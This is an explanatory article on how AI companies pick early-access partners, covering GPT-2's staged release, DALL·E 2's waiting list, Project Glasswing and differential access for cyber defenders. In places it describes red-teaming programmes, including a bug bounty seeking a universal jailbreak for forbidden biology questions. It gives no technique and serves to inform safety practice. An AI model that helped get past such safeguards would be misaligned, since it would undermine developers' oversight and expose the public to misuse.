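# How AI companies choose which outside partners get new models early

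## What is early access to an AI model, and who receives it?

Early access to an AI model means that selected outsiders can use the model, or one of its abilities, before its developer releases it to everyone. These outsiders have varied widely. In March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, let Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, use the new image-reading ability of its GPT-4 model about six months before general release. Blind users asked GPT-4 what was on a menu. In April 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. The companies used it to work out how somebody might break into an operating system.

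Access to a model can be early even if the model is never released to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the April programme, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its partners still got the model's abilities early, because many other companies would probably have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A partner's head start is the time between its first access and the moment when others, including attackers, have the same abilities.

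### Beta tests, paid priority and open release

Unlike early access, a public beta test is open to anyone. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 started in April 2022 with early access in the full sense, for 200 artists, researchers and "trusted users". By that September, OpenAI still labelled it a beta but had dropped the waiting list, and it had more than 1.5 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

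Waiting lists fall between public betas and early access. In its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), OpenAI reported that it was adding up to 1,000 people a week from its list in May 2022. A developer that admits people in order is running a slow public beta, while one that chooses whom to admit is granting early access, and the people waiting often can't tell which is happening.

Paid priority gets a customer faster service on a model they are already allowed to use. The same customer can also have early access. Anthropic's current Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations that the company has vetted, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a faster mode for them at double the price, $16 per million input tokens instead of $8. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) This counts as early access because only vetted organisations can use the model, whether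 or not they pay for the faster mode.

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run it without going through the developer. Early access ends at that point. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, this way in November 2019.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models don't keep this label for long. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the larger versions for fear that they would be used for fake news and impersonation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that students at two universities replicated GPT-2 within nine months.

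GPT-2 is also the usual example of staged release, which now means releasing a model to wider and wider groups, with checks between stages. In 2019, OpenAI instead released larger and larger versions of GPT-2, and studied misuse between releases. It published a version with 124 million parameters (roughly, the numbers in the model's weights) in February, then two larger ones, then the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November. With DALL·E 2, it gave more people access over time.

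*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a way of letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. The service is often an application programming interface, or API, through which a customer's software sends text to the developer's computers and gets an answer back. A developer can monitor how people use the service and cut off their access, but it cannot take back a model file it has released. Publishing most of a model and withholding a piece also does little to help. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft researchers released it without the last bit of code needed to produce text, so it was unusable unless people found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

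Early access concerns who gets a model first, and structured access concerns how they reach it. Solaiman (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. She sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and treats "gating", the choice of who gets in, as a further decision that a developer can combine with a hosted service or even a download. For example, some GPT-2 partners signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model, while others used a secure interface to it.

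A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or cause harm in order to find its faults. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers GPT-4's image ability, describes a good deal of red teaming. For example, medically trained red teamers found that the model could read a medical image correctly and then give a wrong answer to the same question. The card also describes the early access period, about which outsiders often have little other information.

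### Who receives it

A trusted partner is an outside organisation that a developer or a government has approved for early access. The term covers at least six kinds of recipient, each of which gets access on different terms.

Accessibility organisations and other public-benefit groups connect the developer with users whose problems its own staff would not run into, and in return they get a tool that nobody sells yet. University researchers make a similar exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes how four research organisations studied GPT-2 before its full release, on questions such as how extremists might use it and whether software could detect its writing. Their work gave OpenAI evidence for its next decision, while they examined a model that others could not yet study.

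Business customers pay for early access and show the AI company how the model performs in real products. In return, they can start building those products before their competitors. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to a first group that included Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit, it named revenue among its reasons for selling access.

Artists find uses that engineers did not plan for, and their requests test a model's content filters. Artists who tried DALL·E 2 early got a new medium and, from July 2022, the right to sell what they made with it. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* extended that right to images made during the preview period.

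Software defenders find and repair vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. Early access gives them time to make those repairs, and they tell the developer what the model finds and how well the repairs go. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes the fullest case for favouring defenders, and it calls any policy that shapes access for this purpose "differential access". It argues that withholding a model from everyone deprives defenders without stopping attackers, who can steal the model or use an open one slightly less capable than the most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run standing "trusted access" programmes for defenders, which give verified users abilities that the company blocks for everyone else.

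External evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. They give the developer a judgement it can show to governments and customers, and in return they see the model before the public does, though often only briefly.

Governments receive early access as both users and examiners. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos Preview as users, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The US government is also an examiner. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give federal agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. A model is covered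 if its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Agencies get advance knowledge of new models, while developers gain goodwill and, they hope, a smoother release. OpenAI gave roughly that reason in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) for limiting the model to a small group at the government's request.

The kinds overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft received Mythos Preview as defenders, and all three also offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud services.

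### What the access consists of

Two partners with "early access" to the same model may get very different things, most plainly in how long their access lasts. GPT-3's private beta began as a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

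The terms often don't say how long access lasts. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) reviewed the public terms of ten academic access programmes, which are similar to early access, and six gave no duration. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that none of the programmes used by African evaluation projects offered long-term access that renews automatically. Research groups without such access have to plan their work around reapplying.

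Developers also limit how much a partner can use a model, or how many of the partner's people can use it. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a trusted access programme for security work, an organisation may enrol up to 75 people in the middle tier and up to 25 in the top tier.

Some partners pay for early access, some don't, and some pay only after using up free credits. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It later set aside another $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers of open-source (freely shared) software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI published prices with its GPT-5.6 preview, charging $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million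 output tokens for Sol, the largest version.

Safeguards probably matter more than price, because they determine what a partner can do with the model. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so that they could study malicious software and analyze attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI warned partners in the GPT-5.6 preview that safeguards might block legitimate work, and the preview was partly meant to find out how often that happened.

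Evaluators also get different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator asks questions and reads the answers, from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each token. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further. Evaluators often get only black-box access, so they may miss an ability that the model has but that did not appear in its answers.

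Companies vary in how much they disclose about their early-access partners. Anthropic named eleven outside organisations when it launched Project Glasswing and left more than 40 others unnamed. It declined to name about 150 more that it added in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). OpenAI told the US government who its GPT-5.6 partners were but did not name them in its announcement. Bloomberg reported that there were 20, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. Partners also give up some privacy. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must generally let Anthropic retain data on their use so that it can watch for misuse.

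Early-access partners also differ in how freely they can publish. GPT-2's partners had a fair amount of freedom. By August 2019, before the full model was released, two Cornell researchers had written in Foreign Affairs that people found its articles almost as convincing as real ones from the New York Times. By contrast, Project Glasswing's partners share what they can with one another, and Anthropic committed to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons and any repairs it could disclose. Some of that caution is reasonable, because attackers can exploit a published flaw that nobody has repaired, but it also leaves the developer to give the public account of its own programme.

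### Main programmes, 2019 to 2026

- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four sizes, with four research partners.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI opens GPT-3 to selected companies and researchers in a private beta.
- **November 2021:** OpenAI (2021) ends the waiting list for GPT-3.
- **April 2022:** OpenAI starts its limited preview of DALL·E 2.
- **March 2023:** Be My Eyes (2023) announces its test of a GPT-4 visual assistant.
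- **Mid-2023:** More than a thousand developers test GPT-4's image ability for OpenAI.
- **September 2025:** Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview.
- **2 June 2026:** Anthropic adds about 150 organisations; the US President signs Executive Order 14409.
- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic offers Mythos Preview users an upgrade to Mythos 5, Axios reports.
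- **12 June 2026:** Anthropic suspends access to Mythos 5 and its public sibling Fable 5, Red Hot Cyber reports.
- **26 June 2026:** OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners.
- **21 August 2026:** Anthropic widens access to Mythos 5 for defenders.
- **6 October 2026:** Anthropic divides its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers.
- **Late 2026:** Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations only.

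### Equity, conflict of interest and security

Early access raises three concerns. The first is equity, because organisations that the developer does not know, or that cannot meet its requirements, wait longest, however badly they need the model. The second is conflict of interest, because the company deciding whom to trust also sells to many of the candidates, and selective access is, as Axios pointed out, itself a way to make money from a dangerous model. The third is security, because each added partner could leak a password, details of an unrepaired flaw or, if the partner holds them, the model weights.

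## What is a head start supposed to achieve?

How much these concerns matter depends on what the access is for. A developer can have four reasons to give outsiders early access: to learn about a model's faults, to protect people before attackers catch up, to serve people with an unusually strong need for the model, or to make money. In practice, developers often have more than one reason. Shevlane notes that OpenAI put GPT-3 behind a controlled service partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. The distinction still matters because a developer with one place left would choose a different partner for each reason.

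### Learning about faults

A developer should look for people unlike its own staff to help find faults. Solaiman argues that a system built with few perspectives is more likely to work badly for some groups, and that the people most affected by AI rarely work at large technology companies. Professional evaluators find other kinds of fault, but they need more than a login. Charnock and colleagues group evaluators' needs into access to the model, information about it, and time.

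Staged release is also meant to give people time to study a model's harms between stages. It is the second of six levels on Solaiman's gradient, which are fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels let more outsiders audit a model but give its developer less control over how they use it. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on harms takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. The developer may not get that long. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

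A partner that joins for this reason needs time and the freedom to report bad news, but it doesn't have to be large or able to fix anything.

### Protecting others before attackers catch up

If a head start is meant to protect people, the best partners are those whose fixes reach the most people or prevent the worst damage, and the partner's own benefit matters little. A browser maker that fixes a flaw, for example, protects everyone who installs the update. This works only while attackers lack the same ability to find flaws, so the developer has to share the model without losing control of it.

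Shevlane's theory of structured access describes how developers can let people use a model without giving them the model itself. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients can turn away anyone who plans to use it that way, which is easier than removing medical text from the training data. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards or making their own copy. A head start depends heavily on these controls, because one leaked copy can end it for every partner.

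*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as models become more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful, so that only vetted organisations can use the most capable ones. This gives a developer a rough idea of how many partners to have, but not which ones to choose.

The theory of differential access does try to say which ones. *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out three approaches:

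- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk abilities: the developer opens the model widely and encourages defenders to use it.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk abilities: the developer checks identities and puts some defenders first.
- **Deny by Default**, for the most dangerous abilities: a select few defenders get in, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments.

Under all three, the developer should decide what it wants to protect before it picks any defenders. It then considers how safely each one could use the ability and how much other people depend on them. In one of the report's example schemes, the model's operator, perhaps a government, keeps the model to itself and runs test attacks on other organisations' systems as a service.

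Important organisations such as hospitals and water utilities tend to have weak security teams, which makes them riskier partners for early access. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) returns to the IAPS theory a year later and suggests two ways to choose. A developer can prioritise reach, starting with cloud and security companies that already serve many customers, or consequence, starting with energy, water, transport and communications. Either way, the paper argues, a model and free credits won't do much for an organisation that has nobody to run the model. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that developers choose without a full view of the threats, because they lack the government's classified intelligence.

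### Serving people with unusual need

Early access to GPT-4's image ability let Be My Eyes help blind users read things like menus sooner. The purpose was not to stay ahead of attackers. For this kind of head start, the right partner is one whose members would lose the most by waiting and have the worst alternatives.

A partner also has to be able to turn the model into something its members can use. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access, because a model can be available to people who lack the resources to run it, or who find it unusable or of no practical use. For example, an app that speaks the model's answer helps a blind person in a restaurant far more than an API key does. So the developer may need an intermediary to reach the people who need the model.

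An organisation's need for a tool doesn't justify giving that organisation exclusive access, because once the tool works safely, exclusivity just makes other people with the same need wait.

### Commercial advantage

A developer that wants revenue should choose customers who will pay a lot or whose products will show the model off. These partners want a lead over their competitors, and that lead is worth less with each competitor that also gets early access. Defenders have less reason to mind sharing it. A browser maker that has repaired its own software is no less safe when a rival gets the model too, and its users may be safer.

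So if a developer says its programme is meant for protection, a rough test is whether it readily lets in its partners' competitors. A developer that refuses a competitor should explain why, though a refusal doesn't prove a commercial motive, since the competitor may have failed a security check.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A software vendor gets access to a new model on day 0 and ships a fix for a serious flaw on day 30. Every 30 days after that, half of the users who are still unprotected install the fix. If attackers gain the same ability on day 180, five of these 30-day periods have passed and about 97% of users are protected. If attackers gain it on day 90, only two periods have passed and 75% are protected.

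Suppose a second vendor, identical to the first, does not get access until day 120. It ships its fix on day 150, and half of its users are protected by day 180. In general, if such a vendor gets access on day A and attackers gain the ability on day D, the share of its users protected on day D is 1 − ½^((D − A − 30)/30), as long as the fix is out by then.

It is only partly right that vendors with the slowest users should go first, as the table shows. The table still uses day 180 for the attackers and 30 days for the fix.

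| Half the remaining users update every | Protected if access comes on day 0 | Protected if access comes on day 120 | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100% | 88% | 12 points |
| 30 days | 97% | 50% | 47 points |
| 90 days | 69% | 21% | 48 points |
| 365 days | 25% | 6% | 19 points |

Vendors of medium speed lose the most by waiting, because the fastest can catch up and the slowest leave most of their users exposed no matter when they start. Users of the slowest vendors need other protection, such as cutting old machines off from the internet. The number of users also matters. A vendor in the top row with four times as many users as one in the second row should go first, because four times 12.5 points is 50, slightly more than the second row's 47.

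Extending the head start by 30 days, to day 210, would raise the first vendor's figure only from 97% to 98%, while the vendor that joined on day 120 would go from 50% to 75%. The extra time mostly helps vendors that join late, but giving them access on day 0 would help them more. They would then reach 97% by day 180, and the public wouldn't have to wait longer.

The example's invented rate of updating is about right, but its last users update too quickly. *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), covers a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Half had the fix after 27 days where updates were silent, and after 41 days where users had to act. In companies, a fix for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, compared with about 100 days in the example.

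The 30 days for producing a fix look optimistic. Lbath and colleagues sampled reports sent to vendors through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on flaws found by outside researchers. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. If the first vendor needed 100 days, none of its users would be protected on day 90, and 84% would be protected on day 180.

### What the 2026 research adds

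*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the head start as a game in which a lab chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers after defenders get it. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit (a working attack), or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Because attackers can work backwards from it, a patch puts users who don't install it in more danger. The worked example leaves this route out.

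Giving both sides a better model doesn't help defenders much, because they have more steps to get through than attackers do. In the simulation, attacks became about a quarter more frequent as the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and defenders ended up roughly where they had started. Giving defenders a 24-week head start brought attacks down to the earlier level. The gap between the two sides' models protected defenders, so withholding the new model from everyone didn't help either.

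The 168-day figure is too uncertain to plan a release around. With one flaw to fix instead of two, the best head start was 84 days. The speeds of attack and defence came from a panel of five AI-simulated experts, and the penalty for delay was an assumption. The finding that some head start is better than none is more reliable, because it held in 80% to 95% of runs when Landolt and colleagues varied the speeds.

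Delay also brings the commercial reason for a head start into conflict with the protective one. The lab loses money each week it holds a model back, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so it may end the delay too early. But a longer delay has drawbacks for the public too. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that it holds up useful products, makes the developer's claims about its model hard to check, and divides organisations into haves and have-nots.

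There is now some real-world evidence as well as simulations. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. That share fell largely because the firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited didn't change. Disclosing more flaws could have helped attackers exploit more of them, but there's no sign that it did.

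The size of the effect is less certain. Mosk found a rise in disclosures of about 40% when comparing the same firms with 26 large non-Chinese ones, using data only up to May 2026. Mosk also couldn't see whether users installed the fixes, and most of the protection in the worked example depends on that.

### Rivals may release equal models anyway

Holding a model back can look pointless if attackers will soon have an equally good one from somebody else, and they may not have to wait long. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Across twelve security benchmarks, downloadable models trailed closed ones by about eight months.

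Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before an AI ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and thinks society should spend it preparing. The best model keeps getting more expensive to build, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls very quickly once somebody has reached it. So nobody can keep a given hacking ability away from criminals for good, and trying to would take ever more intrusive controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling who gets an ability becomes less feasible as more companies can build it, so people must also reduce the harm it does once it is out.

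On this view, a head start is useful because rivals will catch up. But the objection does defeat any plan in which the developer assumes it alone decides when the head start ends. If attackers caught up on day 120, the first vendor in the example would have protected 88% of its users, while a vendor that joined on day 90 would only just be shipping its fix. Toner also concedes that the buffer may be too short to prevent serious damage if AI advances fast enough.

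### Fixing flaws may be harder than finding them

A model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them may only add to the list of unrepaired flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) represents a company as a network of systems with a limited capacity for repairs, and concludes that finding flaws faster isn't enough to defend it. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expects the problem to be worst in open-source software, where AI can multiply reports without adding anyone to deal with them. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

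Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those reported in smaller, curated batches. Bulk reports also did poorly before AI, and the programmes differ in other ways, so the reporting method may not explain the whole gap.

I think this objection is right about the problem, but it changes who should get access more than whether anyone should.

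A vendor that owns the code can release the fix itself. Mosk found that firms with early access took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by outsiders, although this covers only flaws the firms had fixed and disclosed. Volunteer maintainers need money and people as well as the model, or a partner that sends them a tested patch with each report.

Adding repair capacity can also take the place of a longer head start. In the worked example, a vendor that cuts its repair time from 100 days to 30 gains exactly as much as it would from 70 more days of head start, without making anyone else wait.

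### A small group may miss faults that a large public would find

Large crowds find things that experts miss. Lbath and colleagues report that 70% of the credits for software flaws disclosed in the first ten months of 2026 went to people who had never received one before. Even at the firms with early access to Mythos Preview, reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and Mosk found that most of the increase came from newcomers. These flaws were in ordinary software, not in AI models, but a few dozen partners are unlikely to anticipate everything that millions of users will try.

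Whether it is safe to let the public find a model's faults depends on the fault. If a model misreads menus, the public can discover that and the developer can correct it, with little harm to the people it misled. If a certain prompt unlocks the model's hacking ability, the person who discovers it may use it to hack. Solaiman similarly points out that ChatGPT's simple interface opened it to a broader range of people and also raised the risk of misuse. A developer can limit the dangerous ability to a small group and open the rest of the model to many more people, provided that its safeguards can separate the two.

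## How did laboratories find their first outside users?

Before 2025, AI developers found their first outside users mainly by inviting people privately, drawing on employees' contacts, running waiting lists, or publishing calls for applicants. OpenAI used all four methods between 2019 and 2023, and its programmes are the best documented. It sometimes changed methods for the same model. Between February and May 2022, it opened DALL·E 2 first to invited researchers, then to a group made up mostly of employees and their acquaintances, and then to people on a waiting list.

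### Private invitation

OpenAI chose its four research partners for GPT-2 through private negotiations, which Solaiman and colleagues describe as extensive. It released the two mid-sized versions of the model, with 355 million and 774 million parameters, in May and August 2019.

Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. A team at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after further training on a specialised subject.

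At Cornell, Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. Three sizes of the model each produced 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. People found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. Articles from the two larger models both scored about 75%, close to the real articles.

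Picking the best articles by hand had made the model look better than it was. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain instead used a script to screen out obviously faulty text, and they tested many more articles. The largest model improved on the 774-million-parameter version by less than that version had improved on the 355-million-parameter one. Readers who spotted mistakes often trusted the story anyway because it sounded plausible.

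This was useful evidence for deciding whether to release the largest model. OpenAI had already published the 774-million-parameter version, so withholding the largest one would give people little extra protection if it was only slightly more convincing. OpenAI cited what it had learned from its partners as one of its reasons for publishing both models.

The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist material and found that it learned to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly. The group also tested GROVER, a model from other researchers that can detect machine-written text. GROVER missed most of what the retrained models wrote, but it almost never labelled human writing as fake. So if it flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts, that would be good reason to suspect that a machine was writing them.

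Four partners could do only a limited amount of work, and all of them were in the United States. Anyone could download the smaller versions, so other people did useful work with them without OpenAI having to identify those people in advance. According to Solaiman and colleagues, one team trained the smallest GPT-2 to write convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon. Grammarly used GPT-2 to correct grammar, and a tool called Deep TabNine used it to complete computer code.

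In February 2022, OpenAI also invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2, looking for faults in the model, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so.

OpenAI again had outside experts test its model for GPT-4, in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI (2023) later described its work with such experts as listing risks in particular fields and checking models for harmful abilities. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the group leaned towards Western, English-speaking professionals, which probably affected what they found. For example, a chemist who works in English can judge whether the model's instructions for making a poison would work, but may not notice that the model gives them more readily in another language.

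Inviting people privately gets a developer skilled testers and keeps the model fairly secret. It isn't always fast, as the GPT-2 negotiations showed. It tends to miss experts in fields the developer doesn't know it needs, as well as people who are well known only in their own country or language.

Invited testers may also hold back criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that publishing unflattering results may seem to put their access at risk. It recommends letting a neutral outside body decide who gets access, which would also widen the range of uses.

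### Personal networks

When OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it told reporters that only a "select and screened" group of testers could use it, according to Fortune (2022). OpenAI's own document on the model's risks was more specific about who they were. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* gives the document's figures for a preview of up to 400 people:

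| Group | People |
|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 200 |
| "Company friends" | 165 |
| Creatives | 10 |
| Researchers | "a few" (at most 25, if the total was 400) |

The company friends were OpenAI board members, a few employees of Microsoft (which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI) and some friends and relatives of OpenAI's staff. They took more than four fifths of the 200 places that didn't go to OpenAI employees. If these 200 people are the "artists, researchers, and trusted users" of OpenAI's later timeline, most of them were trusted because of a connection to the company.

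OpenAI acknowledged in the risk document that it had not given out access inclusively, and that this could benefit some groups more than others. It still thought limited access was right overall. OpenAI had capped the preview at 400 people so that its staff could review the images by hand and study misuse.

The need for human review explains why the group was small, but not why it contained so many friends. A different 165 people from outside the company's circle would have made roughly as many images to review. OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview how people might misuse the model, and employees' relatives were probably unlikely to try very hard to misuse it.

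Still, starting with people the staff know has advantages. They are quick to reach, and somebody at the company can vouch for them. If an embarrassing image leaks, it is easier to find out who made it. Such a group may be enough for a first week of testing, when the developer mainly wants to know whether the service works at all.

Only ten of the 400 early places on DALL·E 2 went to creatives, although the model threatened some illustrators' jobs. Early access was also worth money, because a friend of the company could have had three months of work ready to sell when OpenAI began to allow sales in July 2022. Fortune had noted that April that OpenAI's breakthroughs often became products within about 18 months, but DALL·E 2 became one in less than four.

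### Waiting lists

OpenAI began a private beta of GPT-3 in June 2020. It first admitted a limited group of vetted companies and developers. Others had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI kept until November 2021.

Companies could use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. The scholars already had reason to worry, because the model associated Muslims with violence far more than it did other groups. When a Vox reporter asked whether this order made sense, Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the company's strategy had been to do both in parallel and that "maybe that should change for future models". OpenAI did change it for DALL·E 2, barring commercial use during the preview.

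In May 2022, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from DALL·E 2's waiting list. By then the first users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI had used what it learned from them to improve its text filters. By September DALL·E 2 had 1.5 million users, far more than 1,000 a week would have allowed.

Charging for the service let OpenAI admit people faster. According to the company's timeline, the paid beta it launched in July let in more than a million people. Michigan Public (2022) reported that preview users could make 50 images a day, a limit meant to reduce the strain on OpenAI's servers. In the beta, each prompt used one credit. People got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. So the length of the queue had to do with computing costs as well as safety.

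Waiting lists bring in people the company would not have thought to invite. The DALL·E 2 preview began with ten creatives. As it grew, OpenAI counted more than 3,000 artists in over 118 countries using the model.

A waiting list is a poor way to find people with particular skills, and it can't be secret. It also favours people who follow AI news and sign up on the first day. If the developer takes names in order, someone who badly needs the model waits behind people who were only curious but signed up earlier.

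### Open calls with stated criteria

On 19 September 2023, OpenAI announced a Red Teaming Network and asked experts to apply, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023) reported. OpenAI had previously looked for testers before each major release, but now wanted a standing group it could call on at any stage of a model's development.

The call named 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and child safety to law, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages inside other messages). OpenAI's criteria were:

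- expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- a diverse background, including groups that are usually underrepresented
- diversity of location
- fluency in more than one language

Applicants didn't need technical ability or AI experience. The criteria on language and location seem well suited to correcting the GPT-4 group's bias toward Western English speakers. The ban on conflicts of interest is harder to apply, because many of the best people in fields like cybersecurity work for companies that buy AI or compete with it. OpenAI didn't explain what would count as a conflict.

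OpenAI promised to pay members of its red teaming network for their work on projects but did not give a rate. Members could commit as little as five to ten hours a year. They could still publish their other research, but they had to sign non-disclosure agreements for work done through the network, and some of that work could stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI pointed out that it had published many red teaming findings itself.

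These terms suit a hospital doctor who can spare a few evenings and doesn't need a publication. They suit a journalist or campaigner much less well, and a young academic might hesitate to do work that may never appear under their name.

An open call for testers is slow the first time. OpenAI kept applications open for about ten weeks and aimed to tell applicants the result by the end of the year. Once the group exists, the developer can find a tester quickly.

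The call also left OpenAI with a lot of discretion over who joined the network and which members then worked on each model. Someone could meet every criterion, become a member and rarely hear from the company. OpenAI did say it would favour new perspectives in later projects, which should help spread the work among more members.

### Comparing the four methods

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the cases above.

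| Method | Speed | Secrecy | Skill | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private invitation | Fast, unless there is a contract to negotiate | High | High in fields the developer already knows | Low |
| Personal networks | Very fast | Fairly high, but it rests on personal trust | Mixed | Very low |
| Waiting list | As fast as the developer wants to admit people | Low | Mixed | High |
| Open call | Slow at first, then fast | High for the tests, though the call is public | High, including in unfamiliar fields | Medium |

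Publishing a weaker version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can fill some of the gaps left by selecting only a few partners. The developer learns from people it would never have selected, while the partners study the stronger version. This works less well if the stronger model has abilities that the weaker one lacks entirely.

### Which methods are still in use?

Laboratories still commonly invite outside users privately when the group is small or the model is sensitive. Anthropic chose the launch partners for Project Glasswing this way. Professional evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, work under agreements with individual developers. OpenAI has also made private arrangements with users who aren't security experts, including Be My Eyes for GPT-4 and a group of artists for its video generator Sora.

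Developers still take open applications, often alongside invitations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's forbidden biology questions. OpenAI invited biology red teamers from a list it had already vetted and also reviewed new applications. Testing began 22 days after applications opened, and all participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. GPT-5 was already public, so this wasn't early access, but a developer could recruit early testers in the same way, using a vetted list to move quickly and applications to reach some of the people the list leaves out.

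Waiting lists make less sense for a model that is good at hacking, because a person's place in the queue is no evidence of whether they can be trusted. The trusted access programmes of 2026 instead check who users are and what work they do.

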